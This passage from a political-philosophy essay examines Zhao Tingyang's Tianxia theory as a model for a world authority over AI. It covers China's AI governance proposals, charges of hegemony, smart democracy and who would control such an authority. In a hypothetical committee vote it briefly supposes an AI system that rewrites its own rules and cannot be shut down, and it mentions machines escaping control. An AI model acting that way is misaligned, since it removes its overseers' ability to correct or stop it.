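Xi Jinping's speeches often echo the moral language of Tianxia, according to SOAS China Institute's *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025* (2025), but his government's proposals for AI leave authority with sovereign states. Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, anyone supplying AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty, obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction. The Initiative also opposes using an advantage in AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It does support talks within the United Nations on "an international institution to govern AI" (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). States would set up this body among themselves, whereas Zhao wants an authority above states.

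In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* describes it as a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, in which each member could develop AI according to its own circumstances. A commentary from the state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), suggested that the organization start with uncontroversial work such as climate modelling, disaster response and farming. Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University defend China's wider approach in *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* (2025) ("China's Vision for Global AI Governance"), arguing that consultation and common security offer a workable path when countries do not trust one another.

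Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and help make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Guterres attended the signing. In a speech the next day, reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table.

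Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members. Xinhua also quoted him as saying that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building up the abilities of countries in the Global South.

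The first governments signed less than a year after the proposal, so Jiang's complaint that international bodies never get beyond principles is now partly out of date. But governments may have agreed quickly because the organisation asked little of them. Neither the aims that Xinhua reported nor Guo's plans mention inspections or penalties. To restrain the leading developers, the organisation would also need the United States, which is not among the signatories that Xinhua and CCTV named.

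The organisation could still influence a race by offering rewards. In the two-state example, a reward of more than 1 for restraint works as well as a penalty of more than 1 for racing, which fits Zhao's condition that membership must benefit states. But the rewards would have to depend on restraint and be large enough to change a state's decision. Powell's *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* lists what Xi announced in July 2026, including 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These could be valuable to a country with few AI engineers, but a state that expected to win the race would not give up its lead for them.

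## Whether the Tianxia system is a hierarchy

An authority able to stop any state from building super-AI would be the most powerful institution in the world, so it matters who would run it. Zhao says that no country would rule a Tianxia system. Many of his critics, both Chinese and foreign, expect it to have a ruling centre anyway, and some expect that centre to be China.

### Ranks and tribute in the old order

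He Xinhua's *「天下觀」* ("The Tianxia View", 2004) describes the traditional picture of the world as a single ranked order, which thinkers from the Zhou onwards built from ideas of centre and edge, inside and outside. This picture later became the basis of the tribute system, in which neighbouring rulers sent gifts to the Chinese emperor and acknowledged his superiority. Hopwood-Phillips cites Ge Zhaoguang, a historian of Chinese thought, as a critic of Tianxia's muddled history. Ge objects that the old idea sorted people into insiders and outsiders, Chinese and barbarians, superiors and inferiors.

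In Berlin, Zhao blamed Western historians such as John King Fairbank for the confusion between the Tianxia system and the tribute system. He said the Tianxia system ended in 221 BCE, while the tribute system belongs to the Ming and Qing dynasties. The Ming began more than 1,500 years after that date. In his 2008 essay *天下体系的一个简要表述* ("An Introduction to All-under-heaven System"), Zhao calls the division between the Chinese and barbarians a mistake that needs correcting. He treats it as an idea separate from Tianxia, which faded whenever Tianxia was strong.

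The dates do not settle the matter, because Zhao writes in the same essay that the Zhou lords owed the Son of Heaven tribute and service. His view of the barbarians has also shifted. According to Zarrow's summary of *All under Heaven*, Zhao denies there that the old distinction was ethnocentric, so it is unclear what needed correcting.

Ralph Weber, of the University of Basel, told Zhao that he used history too conveniently. When ancient authors disagree, Zhao treats one as completing another, so that rival schools all appear to support the same unified world. Weber also pointed out that Zhao sometimes describes Tianxia as an order that existed and sometimes as one that ought to exist, which lets him switch between the two as his argument requires. Zhao replied that "is" and "ought" are separate in our knowledge of nature but coincide in what people create, since people make institutions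 real by choosing them. This explains how a Tianxia system could come to exist, but it doesn't show whether the system would be good or would do away with the old ranks.

Zhao gave a better answer to Gosepath. He conceded that hierarchy is a serious fault in Confucian ethics and said he had rebuilt Tianxia partly to remove both hierarchy and the dominance of a centre. If he has succeeded, the Zhou ranks are no objection to the new system. But the Son of Heaven could judge disputes between lords because they accepted that he stood above them, and a system without him needs someone else whose judgments the members will accept.

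### Callahan and the charge of hegemony

The best-known objection comes from William Callahan, a professor at the London School of Economics, who concluded in *Chinese visions of world order* (2008) that "Tianxia presents a new hegemony". The China Story's *Tianxia 天下* quotes that line alongside similar warnings from Chinese scholars. In a Chinese-language article printed just before Zhao's 2008 reply, Callahan argued that Zhao's approach to outsiders encourages "a conversion of difference, if not a conquest of it". People who dislike an ordinary empire can live beyond its border, but a world with no outside leaves them nowhere else to go.

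Zhao called the charge a complete misreading. He wrote that Tianxia is anti-imperial and open equally to all peoples, and he suspected that Western readers were projecting their fear of China onto it. In the interview *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future* (2024), he described worries about a China-centred system as "completely unfounded". He argued that a would-be hegemon defeats itself because domination provokes resistance. In Berlin he added that the theory could have come from Liechtenstein or Brazil and that nobody could own the world it describes.

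In his 2008 essay, Zhao distinguishes two ways of dealing with conflict. One removes differences by making everyone alike, which he considers the typical Western method. The other keeps differences and looks for ways they can benefit one another. Zhao claims to offer the second method, but Callahan in effect accuses him of the first.

Yet the essay also contains some evidence for Callahan's view. Zhao writes that Tianxia tries to turn all "others" into "our own people", which is a kind of conversion even if they keep their customs. He predicts that Chinese values may well prove superior, citing as proof the spirit Chinese people showed after the Wenchuan earthquake of May 2008, though he also expects China to absorb useful Western values. A person can think highly of his own tradition without wanting his country to rule, and Zarrow, who suspects Zhao of prettifying Chinese history, still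 concludes that the charge of providing cover for Chinese expansion "clearly does not apply to Zhao".

Zhao's system could produce a hierarchy even if he does not intend one. In his exchange with Zhao, the French philosopher Régis Debray argued that "there can be no unity without a unifying, dominating force". He asked what language the global constitution would be written in, who would nominate the judges of its supreme court, and where the capital would be. Zhao's answer that "the system itself is king" does not address these questions, and neither does his account of the Zhou. In that account, any domain could in principle grow into the new core while the system stayed the same, which means the strongest member is likely to become the core.

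In 2024 Zhao said that his version of Tianxia dismantles the old unity of authority and leaves networks without a single centre. But a network can acquire a centre that nobody designed. The historian Wang Gungwu coined the phrase "American Tianxia" for the present order centred on the United States, and the sociologist Salvatore Babones developed the idea in a 2017 book. In Babones's account, ambitious people everywhere look to America for status and approval, so the United States can influence other countries through their own elites without ruling them.

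*Hegemony in Chinese* (2014) finds a similar problem in the work of Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar who expects China to become a "humane authority" instead of a hegemon. It argues that such visions repeat the hierarchical thinking their proponents condemn in American power. The old Tianxia put China's central plains in the middle of the world. The historian Xu Jilin tries to avoid this hierarchy in *The New Tianxia* (2018) by proposing a version with no centre or ranks. Zhao now says he wants something similar, but without a centre it is even harder to explain who would act against a state that broke a common rule.

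Walter Pfannkuche argued that some minorities will always lose votes in a large society, above all in a world state with no outside, so people should be free to move and regions free to keep different laws. Zhao's theory allows both. He often notes that a Zhou minister who fell from favour could serve another lord without leaving Tianxia. These freedoms would protect someone who disliked the marriage law in one region, but not someone who objected to a decision made for the whole planet, which is the kind of decision Zhao wants the new layer to make.

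### Equality, rights and democracy in Berlin

Gosepath thought the problem was fundamental to Confucian ethics, which assumes that a father knows what is best for his family and a ruler what is best for the people. On this view, the ruler should attend to the people's wishes as a parent attends to a child's. Gosepath objected that people who know too little to judge a ruler cannot tell a good one from a bad one, and asked why people who know enough should obey. Hans Feger, who chaired the Berlin meeting, added that Chinese thought lacks the idea of the self-governing individual and that Confucian values have helped autocrats keep power. Zhao agreed that the lack of this idea of the individual had brought China many disasters, and said that Chinese philosophy should adopt it.

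Luise Müller asked what would keep everyone cooperating, and whether Zhao relied on a central power to punish defectors, on altruism, or on cooperation arising by itself. She used Rousseau's example of hunters who can each catch a hare alone but need one another to catch a deer. Every hunter prefers a share of the deer, but will go after a hare if he doubts that the others will cooperate. Zhao answered that stable rules come either from mature custom or from strong authority, and that altruists are too rare to hold a society together. He trusted neither rulers, who he said may become dictators, nor majorities, whose opinions he described as full of lies and deception, and he said he would be worried to death if he were a politician who had to build a good society.

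Zhao distrusts majorities because, he claims, individual choices do not add up to collective rationality. Voters choose what they want, which may differ from what they need, and there are not enough good things to satisfy every want. He thinks democracy has decayed into "publicracy", the rule of manipulated public opinion.

Zhao would replace it with "smart democracy", adapted from a scheme that the statesman Jizi is said to have offered the Zhou. Jizi's scheme had five votes, one each for the ruler, the ministers, the people and two forms of divination. A proposal backed by both divinations and only one human vote was conditionally acceptable, but one that both divinations opposed could not go ahead even with all three human votes. Zhao keeps one vote for the people and gives two to committees of eminent scholars, one from the sciences and one from the humanities, which should be free of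 government and party control. The people first choose what is desirable, and the committees then approve or veto it according to whether it is feasible.

Many democracies already let unelected judges overrule a majority, and scientists do know more than most voters about what a reactor or a virus will do. But the plan gives two committees the role of the father Gosepath describes. It also relies on a distinction between the desirable and the feasible that is hard to maintain. Physicists can estimate the chance that a machine will escape control, but whether that chance is worth taking depends on what people value. A committee that vetoes the machine as too dangerous has judged both how large the risk is and whether it is worth taking.

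Experts also face the problem of combining separate judgments. Suppose a committee of three agrees to ban an AI system only if it can rewrite its own rules and nobody can reliably shut it down.

| | Can rewrite its own rules | Nobody can reliably shut it down | Ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Expert 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Expert 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

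Each expert's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two grounds for a ban and a majority rejects the ban. Theorists of group choice call this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise no matter how much the members know. A committee can avoid it by voting only on the grounds and using those results to decide on the ban, but an elected parliament could do the same. Any objection to democracy based on this kind of inconsistency therefore also applies to Zhao's committees.

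Robin Celikates, of the Free University, asked who would define harmony and the common interest of humanity. People with deeply different outlooks will disagree about both, and settling that disagreement is itself political. Zhao answered that by harmony he means compatibility, which is a fact about existence and does not belong to any one culture. He is right in easy cases. For example, people don't need to vote to know that two countries cannot both survive a nuclear war with each other. In harder cases, people disagree about what is compatible. Wang and Ma think humans and conscious machines could live together, while Zhao thinks they could not, and we cannot tell who is right from the concept of compatibility alone.

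Zhao also used game theory against equality. The American philosopher John Rawls had asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, and concluded that they would allow inequalities that help the worst-off. Zhao told Feger that cautious players would choose equal shares for everyone, which he called a communist solution that Rawls did not want. This is a mistake, because a cautious player would choose a society in which one party gets 6 and the other 10 over one in which each gets 5, since even the worse-off party gets more.

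Zhao's Confucian improvement would also allow a change from (5, 5) to (6, 10), since both gain. The two principles differ when a society is already unequal. Rawls's would favour a move from (14, 5) to (10, 10), which Zhao's rules out because the first party loses. Zhao's principle gives every party a veto over its own losses, and this veto most benefits whoever starts with the most. A Tianxia system that began with today's distribution of wealth and computing power would tend to preserve it, even if its constitution set no ranks.

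Rights could protect those at the bottom. Christian Neuhäuser, of Dortmund, asked which equal rights people would have, and Zhao described what he calls prepaid human rights. Everyone receives all human rights at birth as an advance, and anyone who violates a right of others loses the corresponding right. According to Zhao and colleagues' record of the debate, his reason is that natural rights, which require nothing in return, let murderers off too lightly, though he supports abolishing the death penalty. Ordinary criminal law already works partly this way, since a kidnapper may lose his own liberty. But someone has to establish that the accused is a kidnapper, so at least the right to a fair trial cannot depend on good behaviour. Zhao's outline makes no exception for that right, and a government could exploit this by declaring its opponents in breach of their duties.

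### The conduct of the Chinese state

Tang Meng Kit, a Singaporean analyst, argues in an October 2025 essay for the SOAS China Institute that harmony can turn into hierarchy when one centre defines virtue. He contrasts the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in September 2025, with the sharp warnings Chinese patrols issued to Philippine ships in the South China Sea weeks later. The initiative promised a fairer world order, a stronger United Nations and an end to "power politics". Tang quotes a South-East Asian diplomat who said it sometimes looked like "hegemonism in multilateral drag".

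Zhao had separated his theory from Chinese policy the year before, in the 2024 interview, where he called it a political philosophy about the future that has nothing to do with diplomacy. He said that every country's strategy still belongs to power politics. He can also point out that the initiative promises to strengthen the United Nations, which he considers hopelessly weak. Tang himself reports that Vietnam has been expanding its own islands in the same sea, much as China did earlier. If rival states behave alike whatever their philosophy, that supports Zhao's complaint about a world made up of states.

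China's conduct at sea can therefore count against a forecast Zhao made, though it cannot refute the Tianxia system itself. In 2008 he wrote that a China that had truly prospered would not seek hegemony and would be better able to turn enemies into friends. China is far richer now, and its neighbours at sea have not become noticeably friendlier. The evidence also bears on how a Tianxia system could begin, because a strong state would have to accept limits it could refuse. Zhao gave Sun Xiangchen an example of a ruler who refused them. He said the first Qin emperor had meant to restore the Tianxia system, until his minister Li Si persuaded him that ruling a smaller but centralised state would give him more real power.

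### Control of a world authority over AI

No critic of Zhao appears to have applied these objections to his plans for AI, but they are stronger there. A state can ignore a bad world policy on trade and wait for a better one, but it could not ignore a ban on super-AI, because the authority behind the ban must be able to overrule every government and laboratory. People would need to know who decides, how to challenge a decision and how to remove those who abuse their power.

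Zhao is clearest about who decides. He lists AI among the matters for the world layer, which would presumably settle them through smart democracy, with a popular vote and, in Zarrow's summary, a veto for each committee. The effect of the vetoes depends on a rule that Zhao does not state. If companies may build anything the authority has not banned, a ban needs the approval of the people and both committees, so a single committee could keep super-AI legal. If companies need permission for each new system, a single committee could stop one that most of humanity wanted. Given his view that nobody should gamble with human existence, Zhao would surely prefer the second rule. That rule would give a few scholars enormous power, and he does not say who would choose them or how long they would serve.

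Zhao says less about the companies that build most advanced AI. Neuhäuser observed in Berlin that more than two-thirds of the world's 200 largest economies are corporations, and asked how a Tianxia system would control them. Zhao admitted he had not studied the question.

A company or country accused of building a forbidden machine would also want to contest the finding. Nobody yet has a reliable test for the kind of self-awareness Zhao fears, so even honest inspectors could get it wrong. Someone other than the committee that made the judgment should hear the appeal, but Debray's question about who would appoint the judges is still unanswered. Zhao could adopt an independent court, fixed terms and published reasons without changing the basics of his theory.

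Removing a world authority over AI would be a harder problem. Zhao admires the military balance that let a few Zhou lords together overthrow a tyrant, but that balance would not suit such an authority. If the leading AI powers together were strong enough to overthrow it, they could also defy it and build what it forbids, and if they were not, the rest of the world would have no chance of removing it by force. Elections or a court could still dismiss its officers, but only as long as whoever commanded the inspectors and the troops obeyed the result. The same risk exists under national constitutions, though people whose government ignores its courts can at least flee abroad or hope for foreign help.

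AI could make the Tianxia system more hierarchical. Zhao said in 2024 that building the system will itself require advances in AI, and inspectors monitoring every large data centre in the world would certainly want to use it. The authority might then control the most capable machines that anyone was allowed to run. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that a new despotism that would rule through technology was approaching. If morality exists only where everyone is weak, as he told Gosepath, the authority's officers would have less reason for restraint than any previous ruler. Zhao has not yet explained what would keep them weak.
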